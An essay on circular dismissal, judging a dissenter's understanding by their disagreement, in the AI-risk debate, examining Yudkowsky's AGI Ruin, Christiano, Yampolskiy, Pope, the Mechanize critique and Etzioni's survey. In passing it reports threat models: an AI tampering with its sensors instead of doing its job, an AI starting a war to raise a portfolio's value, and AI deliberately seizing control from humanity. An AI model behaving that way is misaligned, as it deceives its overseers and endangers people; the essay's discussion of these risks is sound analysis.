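# Defining expertise by agreement: circular dismissal in debates about AI

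## What the circular dismissal is

A person makes a circular dismissal when they reject someone's disagreement on the ground that the other person does not understand the subject, and their only evidence for this is the disagreement itself. This can happen in any subject that takes some learning. It matters in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe because people on both sides do it, and there is not yet an outcome that could settle who understood the subject. An exchange from July 2017 shows how hard a circular dismissal can be to recognise.

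In a live broadcast on 23 July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, criticised people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" about AI. He said "I don't understand it" and called such talk "pretty irresponsible", according to *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017). Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had recently told a meeting of American governors that AI was the greatest risk civilisation faces. Two days after the broadcast, Musk replied on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

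Musk and Zuckerberg took opposite sides in a dispute that has continued long after their quarrel. The alarmed are people who think advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe or human extinction. They usually worry that a very capable system will pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended, and that people will be unable to stop it. Musk gave the example of an AI whose owner tells it to maximise the value of a portfolio, and which buys defence stocks and starts a war. The dismissive are people who think that this risk is negligible, that the worry is confused, or that it doesn't deserve attention now. Zuckerberg's remarks, which the World Economic Forum (2017) reported at greater length, are typical of this group. He said that people can use any technology for good or bad, that builders should take care, and that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better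 diagnosis of the sick. Many people hold views in between.

The public record does not settle whether Musk's reply was a circular dismissal. He cited a private conversation but, as SiliconANGLE (2017) noted, did not explain what was said in it or how Zuckerberg's understanding fell short. Zuckerberg may have mistaken the worry for a different one, such as that robots would come to hate people, or been unable to explain why anyone thinks a harmless-sounding goal might lead to harm. Even a listener who shared his optimism could have recognised that as a gap. Musk would then have been making a fair discount, which means giving a person's opinion less weight because of a shortcoming that one can show without assuming who is right. But Zuckerberg may instead have understood the whole argument and remained unpersuaded, and Musk may have treated that disagreement as the limitation. A transcript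 would show which happened. The dismissal was circular if nothing Zuckerberg could have said, while remaining optimistic, would have led Musk to call his understanding adequate.

*Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that when a Twitter user asked Musk to set out strong arguments in writing, he replied that a movie was coming soon. That evening Zuckerberg posted about a Facebook paper that had won an award at a computer vision conference, which Vanian read as a rejoinder. The award is good evidence that Facebook employed people who could build AI, but much weaker evidence about whether building it is dangerous. The two men may well have disagreed about which expertise was relevant, that is, which knowledge and skill make a person more likely to answer the disputed question correctly. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine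 learning, told *Wired* that he and others had "tried to educate" Musk about real and imaginary dangers and had not "made a dent". This dismissal of Musk is open to the same doubt, since he may have failed to understand what they told him, or he may have understood it and disagreed.

### Why a dissenter's opinion counts at all

A dissenter offers an argument, which you can examine for yourself, and also the fact that someone who has looked at the question disagrees with you. Circular dismissal targets that fact, so it helps to see why the disagreement should carry any weight.

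The philosopher Elga (2007) begins *Reflection and Disagreement* with a weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 60%. Elga gives it 60% too, because he knows that she has more information and knows how to use it. Her opinion is evidence for him, much as a barometer reading would be. An opinion that conflicts with yours is evidence for the same reason. If a colleague adds up the same figures and gets a different total, you have some reason to think you made a mistake, even before you see the working.

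How much weight an adviser's opinion deserves depends on how good the adviser is. If Elga's forecaster is drunk, you should defer to her less, even though her data are excellent. That discount is fair because you can see that she is drunk without having any opinion about the rain. Elga therefore separates two questions: how far to trust an adviser's judgement, and what to do with the adviser's opinion given that degree of trust. His paper is about the second. He offers no general answer to the first, because judging the abilities of dentists, mathematicians and gossipy neighbours is a vast problem that differs from field to field. In a circular dismissal, the speaker takes a shortcut and judges the adviser's ability by the adviser's answer.

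### The argument in steps

Let C be the disputed conclusion and D the person who rejects it. The reasoning is the same whether C is "advanced AI threatens human survival" or "talk of AI threatening human survival is nonsense."

1. On the question of C, only the opinions of people who understand the subject count.
2. To understand the subject is to accept C.
3. D rejects C.
4. So D does not understand the subject.
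5. So D's rejection of C counts for nothing.

The last two lines follow from the first three. Line 1 is too strong as stated, since a half-informed opinion is worth something, but most people believe a milder version of it. Line 3 is a fact about D, so whether the argument succeeds depends on line 2.

The obvious way to find out whether line 2 is true is to identify the people who understand the subject, using a test that doesn't mention C, and then see what they think of C. But anyone who has such a test hardly needs line 2, because they can give the test to D. If they have no such test and instead strike each dissenter off the list of people who understand, everyone left on the list will agree with them, whatever C is.

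Suppose, for example, that 100 people have studied the question, and 60 accept C while 40 reject it. A believer in C who reasons by the five lines will count only the 60 as informed. An opponent who applies the same reasoning to "not C" will count only the 40. Each can then report that informed opinion is unanimous. Because the procedure produces unanimity for both a claim and its denial, it cannot help anyone find out which is true.

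The procedure is also one-sided, because the speaker counts agreement as support from someone who knows but never counts dissent as evidence against his view. If he keeps doing this, he may end up bootstrapping, which means concluding that he is a better judge than the people who disagree with him merely because he has counted each disagreement as their mistake.

### Three strengths of the move

People who say "he disagrees, so he doesn't understand" may mean different things by it, and not all of them are arguing in a circle.

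At its strongest, the claim makes agreement part of the meaning of "understanding". D could pass any examination and state every argument for C better than its believers do, and still not count as understanding the subject without accepting C. For a very few subjects this is reasonable. Elga remarks that if a friend denies that 1 + 1 = 2, you may well not treat the friend as an equal on the matter, since such a simple truth is bound up with your basic reasoning. You would wonder whether the friend knew what "plus" meant. But a claim about what future machines will do, and what companies and governments will do about them, is different, because a person can know what all the words mean, follow the reasoning, and still judge the outcome differently.

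A speaker may instead grant that a person could understand without agreeing, or agree without understanding, yet accept only agreement as evidence of understanding. This is probably the more common form and the harder one to notice in oneself, because the speaker can sincerely say that he has nothing against informed critics, even though he never recognizes a critic as informed. He also doesn't check whether the people who agree with him understand. The reasoning is still circular, because D's dissent shows a lack of understanding only if C is true and understanding leads people to accept it, and D's dissent was supposed to be a check on that.

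The modest version treats disagreement as one piece of evidence among others, and it need not be circular at all. Sometimes an opinion alone can convict its holder. If Elga's forecaster announces that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, he will conclude that she is crazy, and rightly, because what everyone knows about rain is far firmer than anyone's trust in a particular forecaster. In less extreme cases the inference depends on facts about who believes what. Take some invented figures. Half the people who talk about a subject pass a neutral test of understanding and half fail. Of those who pass, 90% accept C; of those who fail, 50% do. You learn only that D rejects C. The probability that D would fail the test is then

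(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%.

That is a respectable but provisional reason to suspect that D has missed something. D can take the test, and passing it would remove the suspicion. The strength of the reason also depends heavily on the figures. If only 60% of those who pass accept C, the same calculation gives 0.25 / 0.45, about 56%, which is hardly more than the 50% you started with. So a speaker who wants to treat dissent as a sign of ignorance needs some evidence that learning the subject leads people to accept C, gathered without using C to decide who had learned it.

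### Two meanings of "epistemic peer"

Philosophers who write about disagreement usually discuss it using the term "epistemic peer", meaning someone as well placed as you to answer a given question. They do not all define the term the same way, and the difference matters here.

King (2012), in *Disagreement*, quotes Thomas Kelly's 2005 definition of peers. Two people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. At least in principle, a third party could check these qualifications without asking what either person had concluded.

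Elga defines the term by results. You count a friend as a peer about a claim you are both about to judge if you think that, supposing the two of you end up disagreeing, you are equally likely to be mistaken:

P(you are mistaken | you disagree) = P(your friend is mistaken | you disagree).

If you and your friend disagree about a yes-or-no claim, exactly one of you must be wrong, so each side of the equation is one half. Elga says that his usage is nonstandard. His brief defence is that if you think your friend is more likely to be the one in error when you disagree about a claim, it would be odd to call the two of you peers on that claim, however clever, honest and well read you take your friend to be.

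On Elga's definition, anything that helps predict who would be right is relevant to whether someone is a peer, and a person's other beliefs may help predict it. You might think D is brilliant and fair-minded but has been wrong on many allied issues, which are questions that are closely linked to the disputed one and tend to divide the same people. Unlike Kelly's list, Elga's definition makes that record directly relevant, so it is the natural starting point for anyone who wants to defend judging people by what they believe.

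Elga asks for the estimate you would make before thinking the disputed issue through and before learning what your friend concluded or, if it is too late for that, the estimate you would make with both set aside. This estimate can take account of D's views on neighbouring questions but not D's rejection of C, so it does not justify the circular dismissal. David Christensen's principle of Independence similarly requires you to judge a dissenter's credentials without relying on the reasoning behind your own disputed belief.

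Kelly's definition can also mislead because hardly anyone satisfies it. King imagines two veteran metaphysicians who trained at similar schools, have published widely on the same problem and have discussed it for years. Their evidence overlaps but is not the same, so they are not strictly peers. To get strict peers, he has to invent two philosophers who read the same articles, attend the same conferences and log their hours of study until the logs match. By that standard, "D is not my peer" is true of nearly every opponent in the AI dispute, where an engineer and a philosopher may have read almost nothing in common. But that does not mean D is worse placed. King thinks that when it is unclear which of two people has better evidence or judgement, this alone puts pressure on both their beliefs.

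### Older relatives of the move

The English philosopher Antony Flew described a similar move in the 1960s, and Philosophy Now's obituary, *Antony Flew*, retells his example from his 1975 book *Thinking About Thinking*. A man declares that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When someone points out that Angus McSporran does, the man replies, "Ah, then he's not a true Scotsman". This revision protects the claim from being false, but the claim no longer tells us what Scots eat for breakfast. Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* describes this as making a claim true by making it less informative. "Nobody who understands AI rejects C" can change in the same way. It starts as an informative claim about people, but when somebody names a dissenter with thirty years in the field, it becomes "nobody who *really* understands AI rejects C".

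A blog essay, *Defining the No True Scotsman Fallacy* (2011), argues that redefining a word is not an inference, so strictly speaking the move contains no faulty inference. The harm comes afterwards, when the speaker persuades himself that his original claim has survived, even though there are still Scots who sugar their porridge and dissenters who understand AI in the ordinary sense. *Is Flew's No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?* (Anderson, 2017) argues that the move is not a fallacy in some contexts, including discussions about how to classify things. That seems right, and it allows for a speaker who can say what real understanding consists of without mentioning C. Flew's porridge purist only wants to save a generalisation about Scots, whereas the person who dismisses D also uses the generalisation as a reason to ignore what D thinks about something else.

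In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described a kind of definition that gives a familiar word a new conceptual meaning "without substantially changing its emotive meaning", as quoted in Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1997). CNRS's *Definition (4)*, an entry in a French dictionary of argumentation, sets out his example, in which two people discuss a friend with little education and few literary references. One says the friend lacks culture. The other, wanting to raise the friend's standing, replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and so has deeper culture than many better-schooled people. The word now covers different qualities but is still praise. People respect "understanding" too, because it ordinarily means being able to explain, predict and answer hard questions. A speaker who quietly makes it mean "accepts C" keeps that respect, which the phrase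 "agrees with me" would not carry.

Aberdein accepts such definitions if the speaker makes plain which theory the new meaning comes from and justifies the change, including why the new meaning should have the old word instead of a new one. A believer in C might meet the first condition by saying, "By understanding AI I mean, among other things, seeing that C." This misleads nobody, but when the believer then says "D lacks understanding," the audience learns only that D rejects C, which they already knew.

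The CNRS entry also criticises Stevenson for accusing only the friend's defender of persuasive definition, although the critic was using the traditional definition to deny that the friend was cultured. Something similar happens in the AI dispute when one side takes understanding to mean skill in building the systems and the other takes it to mean familiarity with the arguments about risk. Each definition favours the side that uses it, but neither is obviously a trick, and the two sides may sincerely disagree about which expertise is relevant.

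The closest of these related ideas comes from Popper's *Was ist Dialektik?*, the German text of an essay first printed in *Mind* in 1940. Popper was criticizing Hegel's dialectic, which holds that thought develops through contradictions. He observed that critics of a theory work by finding a contradiction, either within the theory or between the theory and the facts. If the theory's defenders hold that contradictions are to be expected, no criticism can count against it. Popper called this "reinforced dogmatism". He thought that orthodox Marxists had inherited it, and that they used the theory under attack to explain the objections to it, by answering that the critic had failed to understand the dialectic.

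Popper's dogmatist is worse off than someone who only dismisses D in a circle. The second person no longer counts D's opinion as evidence, but can still listen to D's argument and be convinced by it, and may have excellent grounds for C that have nothing to do with D. The two errors can combine when believers in C also have a theory of why people reject it. Someone alarmed about AI may hold that people are bad at imagining dangers without precedent. Someone dismissive of the danger may hold that fear of AI is a new form of an old religious dread of the end of the world. Either theory could be true of many people. Someone who holds one argues in a circle only when they apply it to D solely because D disagrees.

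## The move among people alarmed about AI

People who are alarmed about AI seldom say outright that understanding the danger means agreeing that it exists, but some of what they write about competence comes close. The best-known example is in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a widely read document from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a list of 43 numbered points by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone if companies build it in anything like the present way. Most of the points concern alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims compatible with human survival. The last seven are about the people working on that problem.

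### Who counts as a peer

In point 39, Yudkowsky says that he worked out the difficulties "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying that nobody prompted him. He finds it hard to expect good work from anyone who had to wait for a persuasive argument. He says that the ability to notice lethal problems unaided is opaque to him and that he doesn't know how to teach it.

In point 40, Yudkowsky applies this to proven geniuses from other fields. He doubts that a funder could get great alignment work by paying them $5 million each, because they made their names in fields where it soon becomes obvious whether a result is good, and they may do worse without that feedback. He writes that they "probably do not know where the real difficulties are" and cannot tell good work from bad. In point 41, he says that reading the document and nodding along does not make anyone a core alignment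 researcher. That requires the ability to write it from scratch with no prompting, which he says "is what makes somebody a peer of its author".

Much of this is not circular. Someone with no opinion about AI could study whether skill in fields with quick feedback carries over to fields without it. Yudkowsky also doesn't count agreement as understanding, since a reader who merely agrees with him fails his test too. He says some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, and he treats finding the mistakes as the same ability as writing the list, so a peer could presumably reject many of its points. He allows that talented people in their twenties who have done the reading have better odds than a stranger. He is also discussing who can do the research, a narrower question than whose opinion about the danger deserves weight.

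The test in point 41 of *AGI Ruin* is circular because a peer must write, unprompted, a list of reasons why AGI will kill everyone, and only someone who already believes that it probably will would do so. A researcher who thought of the same technical difficulties on her own, but concluded that engineers would probably deal with most of them in time, might write a research plan, a textbook chapter, or nothing. She would not write *AGI Ruin*, so by this test she has not shown that she is Yudkowsky's peer. Agreement is not enough to pass, but it is very nearly required. If someone uses the test to decide whose opinion on the danger counts, every dissenter fails, as in the cruder version where understanding means agreeing.

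Nobody can take the test any longer, because everyone who has read the list has been prompted. The only usable evidence is what people wrote before June 2022. Yudkowsky observes that apparently nobody else had written such a document, and he takes this as a sign that nobody else could. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a capable person was to write one. If ten people could have written the list and each had a 5% chance of doing so, the probability that none of them would is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The absence of another list would therefore be likely even if Yudkowsky had ten peers. If each had a 50% chance, the probability would be about one in a thousand, and the absence would be strong evidence against there being ten such people. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that others had the knowledge but could not write clearly, though he doubts it, and he doesn't consider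 that they might have chosen to spend their time on other things.

In his preamble he makes two smaller charges of incomprehension, and only the first is fair. He writes that anyone who says he demands perfect alignment has "failed at reading comprehension". That is harsh, but readers can check it, because he has just said he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also tells readers who don't see for themselves why "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" are true that they need a different introduction. Orthogonality is the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The second charge is unfair because he gives the same advice to newcomers, who may well need an introduction,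 and to people who have read several and have an objection.

### Allies who fail the test

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), answered point 41 directly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky's document is mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize. In his view, it mainly collects points people had already made, and Yudkowsky's choice of which ones matter reflects his own interests. He adds that more careful arguments about more important difficulties were appearing elsewhere, such as ARC's December 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows.

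By Christiano's count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of them are also on that list. One is that an AI which people judge through cameras and other sensors can tamper with the sensors instead of doing the job. Another is that an AI trained to predict human judgements will also learn people's mistakes. Christiano was assessing his own group's work, and Yudkowsky might dispute the claim of equal severity. Still, the report was public before *AGI Ruin*, and it is the sort of document Yudkowsky inferred nobody else could produce.

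Christiano thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, that this could happen as an abrupt coup, and that no current plan for alignment is likely to work without a lot of revision. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much researchers can learn from experiments before mistakes become fatal, whether AI will speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and how confident anyone should be. Yet Yudkowsky wrote that humanity still had only one person able to produce such a list. If that ability were the standard for an informed opinion on AI risk, Christiano's opinion would be excluded along with the sceptics', leaving no body of informed opinion to consult.

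Two people who know the same things can easily write different lists. In the LessWrong comments on *AGI Ruin*, one participant quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, as saying that anyone writing an overview of AI safety must make trade-offs based on what they personally think is most important. Demanding that someone produce Yudkowsky's list therefore partly means demanding that they share his priorities, which are among the things in dispute.

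Christiano also discounts Yudkowsky's expertise, saying that he has no special knowledge of how research makes progress and is mostly ignorant of the current state of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. He doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, that is, state his opponents' view well enough to be taken for one of them. He also mentions Yudkowsky's wrong prediction that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson as evidence about his grasp of science. That error may be weak evidence about his judgment on alignment, but anyone can look it up, and it would count against him by the same small amount whether or not AI is going to kill everyone.

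### Sceptics as deniers

Outsiders who must decide what to do about AI mostly want to know which experts to believe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) addresses this by classifying doubters. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines a denier of AI risk as someone who rejects the scientific consensus about it, or doubts that consensus without good reason. He adapts this definition from accounts of climate change denial. He thinks "denial" is the right word for rejecting even the risks of existing systems. He is willing to use "scepticism" for doubt about superintelligent machines, which would far exceed human abilities, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a machine.

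He then describes six kinds of sceptic. Some have no training in AI safety. Some are the "wrong experts", who know a branch of AI such as computer vision but haven't studied safety. Some belong to sceptics' organisations and question everything by profession. The others have not read the literature, have met only weak versions of the arguments, or have a bias or conflict of interest.

Most of these would be fair reasons to give someone's opinion less weight if they were true of that person. You can find out whether someone has read the main books, or whether their income depends on selling AI, without first deciding if AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy is also right that someone can be an expert in the wrong subject, as an authority on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. His comparison with medicine is less convincing. He says we listen to cancer specialists rather than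 lawyers about cancer, but cancer specialists have patients who live or die, and other people can count them. Safety researchers have no comparable record with superintelligent machines, as Yampolskiy's own remark about testing implies. Their training is good evidence that they know the arguments, but much weaker evidence that they judge those arguments better than an outsider who has also learned them.

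The word "consensus" is also a problem, because the consensus that Yampolskiy accuses sceptics of rejecting is that of the AI safety community, and people who find the arguments for the risk persuasive are surely more likely to join that community. Climate scientists had much less reason to choose their field because of a prior belief about warming, and they have a long record of measurements to show anyone who doubts them. Yampolskiy also cites open letters that thousands of practitioners signed. But when sceptics claim that most AI researchers are unworried, he replies that this misrepresents the researchers and that facts are not decided by vote anyway, which would make the signatures irrelevant too.

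None of Yampolskiy's six sorts of sceptic is a person who has read the best work, understood it, has nothing to gain and remains unpersuaded. He presents the six as the most common kinds, so he does not rule such a person out. Later, though, he writes that it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best literature and stay unconvinced of its scientific merits, and he recommends education as the remedy for denial. The claim about sharp minds may be right as a general prediction, though he gives no figures for how many have studied that literature. Surveys can test it, as Severin Field's survey of AI experts later did in part. But the claim is circular when used to judge a particular reader, because it implies that anyone who stays unconvinced must be either dull or badly read, and one can always say there was something better to read.

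Yampolskiy is more generous to sceptics elsewhere. He calls them very smart and ethical people, credits those who doubted early promises of human-level machines with improving the field, and says that scepticism about predicted events is intellectually defensible. He discloses that he would benefit if AI safety research grew. Because safety researchers have biases of their own, he even proposes that juries of scientists from outside the field might weigh the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about non-experts, since the jurors would be non-experts, but it is a better idea than the complaint because nobody would choose the jurors for their opinion of the danger. So Yampolskiy allows for a competent sceptic in principle, though he gives no example of one who doubts the risk from AI.

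### Critics who speak the language

Quintin Pope would be hard to place in that classification. He does alignment research and calls himself an "alignment insider", and in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) he put the chance of doom at around 5%. He was responding to a podcast on which Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope had noticed people complaining that optimists never engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments, and he cites an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. According to Hanson, small groups with counterintuitive beliefs tend to develop a private language, which sceptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn. The outsiders therefore object on broad grounds that the belief is implausible, without addressing the insiders' detailed arguments.

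Hanson's observation helps explain why the charge of incomprehension so often seems true to the person making it. The insider hears a critic misuse a term, or ignore a step that everyone in the group knows, and concludes that the critic is out of their depth. The critic may not understand that step but can still have a good broad objection. A person who has never heard of instrumental convergence can point out that many groups have predicted the end of the world and all have so far been wrong. It is also reasonable not to learn the vocabulary of every small group with a startling belief, since there are so many. People who do learn it are probably more sympathetic than average to begin with, so insiders will mostly hear agreement from people who know the terms and disagreement from people who don't, whether or not the insiders are right.

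Pope had learned the terminology, and he goes through the podcast claim by claim. Yudkowsky had pictured the space of possible minds as a vast sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny part of it. Pope answers that this picture is misleading because the minds people could build in the near future occupy only a small part of that space. Most of them will learn from human-written text, which makes them more like us than the picture suggests.

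Pope also criticizes Yudkowsky's ice cream example. Evolution shaped people to eat what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and they ended up loving a food that didn't exist at the time. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training a system for one thing can produce a system that wants another. Pope attributes the taste for ice cream to brain circuits, produced by evolution, that deliver a reward when people taste sugar, fat and salt. When a person eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Without the reward, the taste would not develop. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding systems for bad actions. He grants that this is not easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact form they don't know. He thinks existing methods can address the problem, while Yudkowsky suspects that they need replacing.

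Pope may be wrong about either of these, but anyone who thinks so has specific sentences to dispute and can't fairly say that he never learned the argument. One critic doesn't show how common such critics are. But "nobody who understands AI risk doubts that we are doomed" is a claim about everyone, and Pope is a counterexample unless someone can say what he has misunderstood. He doesn't dismiss the danger either, since a one in twenty chance of doom would alarm most people.

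### The quarrel over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares set out their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One of the sharpest attacks on it came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence and that its theory makes no testable predictions about present systems. They call its method "more theology than science", by which they mean that it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist.

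Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training an AI and evolution. Natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by making many small changes to their internal numbers, can adjust every one of those numbers. They conclude that developers have much finer control over an AI than evolution had over us.

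Several people replied by naming an error, and the best of these replies concerns this argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user reposted the essay, one commenter points out that developers adjust all those numbers with a simple scoring formula and a standard update rule, which together would easily fit into DNA. Developers can have access to every number without knowing what to do with it. The commenter accepts that control could become much finer if people understood networks better, but says that current practice is nowhere near that. This is a real objection, because someone who has never thought about whether AI is dangerous could follow it and decide whether it works.

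S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, reprinted the whole essay with comments between the paragraphs. The Mechanize founders say that the book never lays out its premises, so S.K. supplies them chapter by chapter. They also say that people rarely catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. Some of the comments are weak. S.K. disputes the claim that developers can make AI safe by gradual improvement by recounting events from *AI 2027*, but that is a fictional scenario about the near future, so its events are not evidence. Still, S.K. nearly always says which sentence is wrong and why, which makes the weak comments easy to spot.

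Other replies give a critic less to answer. The first commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion says only that Yudkowsky long ago anticipated people who insist on empirical evidence, and links to a page called "logical rudeness". When asked what other kind of evidence the essay neglected, the commenter quotes its phrases about empirical research. At this point readers have learned only that the essay contains a mistake that people familiar with Yudkowsky's writings would recognise. Someone else then argues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today settles little.

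Another participant there, largely convinced by the case for doom, objects that the essay attacks a weak version of it. The book says that AIs will have alien preferences, but the participant argues that the case doesn't need this claim, because a superintelligence pursuing anything short of what people collectively want would be disastrous. An opponent replies that this is a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not recognise as theirs. It is fair to tell critics that they have missed the best argument if you then state it, as this participant does, but critics who answer a book's argument have not misunderstood the book just because its readers can think of a better one.

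Still others question the authors' motives. One commenter finds it hard to read the essay in good faith because its authors run a company that profits from faster AI. A conflict of interest can justify giving an argument less weight, but MIRI's staff have one too, since they earn their living from their view of the risk. Barnett replies that he held his opinions before he had any plan to start the company, and cites hundreds of posts and comments from 2023 onwards as evidence. He describes himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to speed AI up. Those posts and comments are much better evidence of what he understands than his salary or his conclusion.

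Yudkowsky joined the discussion to answer a similar charge about money. He pointed out that he had publicly changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001, when he realised alignment might be a problem, and in the early 2020s, when he decided technical work would not be finished in time. This is good evidence that he can abandon a position. However, both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show what would persuade him that the danger is small.

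A commenter in the same discussion reports that Yudkowsky had called people who expect AGI to take more than thirty years no smarter than a potted plant. Yudkowsky says that someone had asked whether people deserved credit for predicting, in 2025, that AGI was less than thirty years away, and he replied that this showed only that they were smarter than a potted plant. In his version, he gives little praise for a short forecast and says nothing directly about people with long ones, but he is still judging people's intelligence by their answer to a disputed question.

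The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a critical review of the book, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded with *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bensinger took MacAskill to be broadly content with how AI development was going. MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him on several points. For example, he did not want governments to sit back, and he did not oppose their monitoring of computing power. He put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and wanted many different measures against it at once.

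Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, pressed Bensinger on how he had read a line in the review where MacAskill called that risk enormously important. Bensinger said the line had hardly stood out to him and might have been a polite way of saying the chance was one in ten thousand. He conceded that he had been overconfident and had misrepresented MacAskill's view, though he still thought many of MacAskill's arguments were "bad and misinformed". Shlegeris thought this mistake was common at MIRI. In his view, when someone says that things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people there hear a plan that is guaranteed to work.

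Bensinger complained in turn that critics of the book often take it to say that present work on alignment is irrelevant to superintelligence, when it says that the work is insufficient. MacAskill replied that, if so, he still could not see how anyone could be so confident that it would be insufficient. Each man had identified a misreading and could point to the words that showed it. Clearing these up narrowed the quarrel, but they still disagreed about how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it, so misunderstanding cannot have been the only cause.

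The same discussion contains a plainer case of the circular move, this one about seriousness rather than understanding. MacAskill had described a potential donor who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously but thought stopping AI development was a dumb idea because it would never happen. A commenter doubted that the donor took the risk seriously at all, and the only reason given was the donor's opinion of a halt. But a person can believe a danger is grave and still think one remedy for it is hopeless.

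## The move among people who reject the alarm

People who dismiss the danger of AI seldom need to invent a test of competence like Yudkowsky's, because the field already has public ones. Learned societies elect fellows, juries award prizes, and anyone can look up what a researcher has built. These tests don't depend on a person's opinion about catastrophe, so using them is not circular. The reasoning becomes circular when someone claims that the people who build AI are unworried, then finds a reason to discount a builder who is worried. Other sceptics ignore credentials and argue that anyone who understands AI knows it is a tool without goals, so fear of it can only be a misconception.

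### A poll of "the people who should really know"

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* called "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was answering Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known. Bostrom had drawn on surveys of AI researchers, and Etzioni responded with his own survey of what his subtitle called "the people who should really know".

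AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for contributions that usually span ten years or more. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. Etzioni counted the last two answers, which 74 of the 80 gave, as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few of the respondents saw AI as a threat.

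Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Russell was one of the 80 who had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's article counted him as unworried, although he was worried. It would have counted Bostrom the same way, since he thought the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late dates. A person can expect a danger to be decades away and still want to prepare for it, as many people do with climate change.

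The 20 Fellows who answered "never" cannot have feared superintelligence, though they may have feared something less. The other 60 could have held any opinion about the danger, so the replies are consistent with anywhere from none to 60 Fellows fearing superintelligence. Etzioni chose his experts by a neutral test, since being unworried about AI is not a condition of becoming a Fellow. But he interpreted their answers in a way that counted worried experts as unworried, which had much the same effect as excluding them.

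Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, did ask about danger, and reported that experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Dafoe and Russell add that more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied put the chance of such an outcome from human-level AI at 15% or higher. This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but it isn't strong. "Bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, also points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people.

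Walsh also gives a reason to be wary of the survey as a whole. Its largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. Of the delegates there, 64% replied, compared with 31% of everyone approached, and those who replied tended to expect human-level machines sooner than the other respondents did. People who devote their careers to general intelligence are probably more likely to think it is near, so it is fair to give their forecasts less weight.

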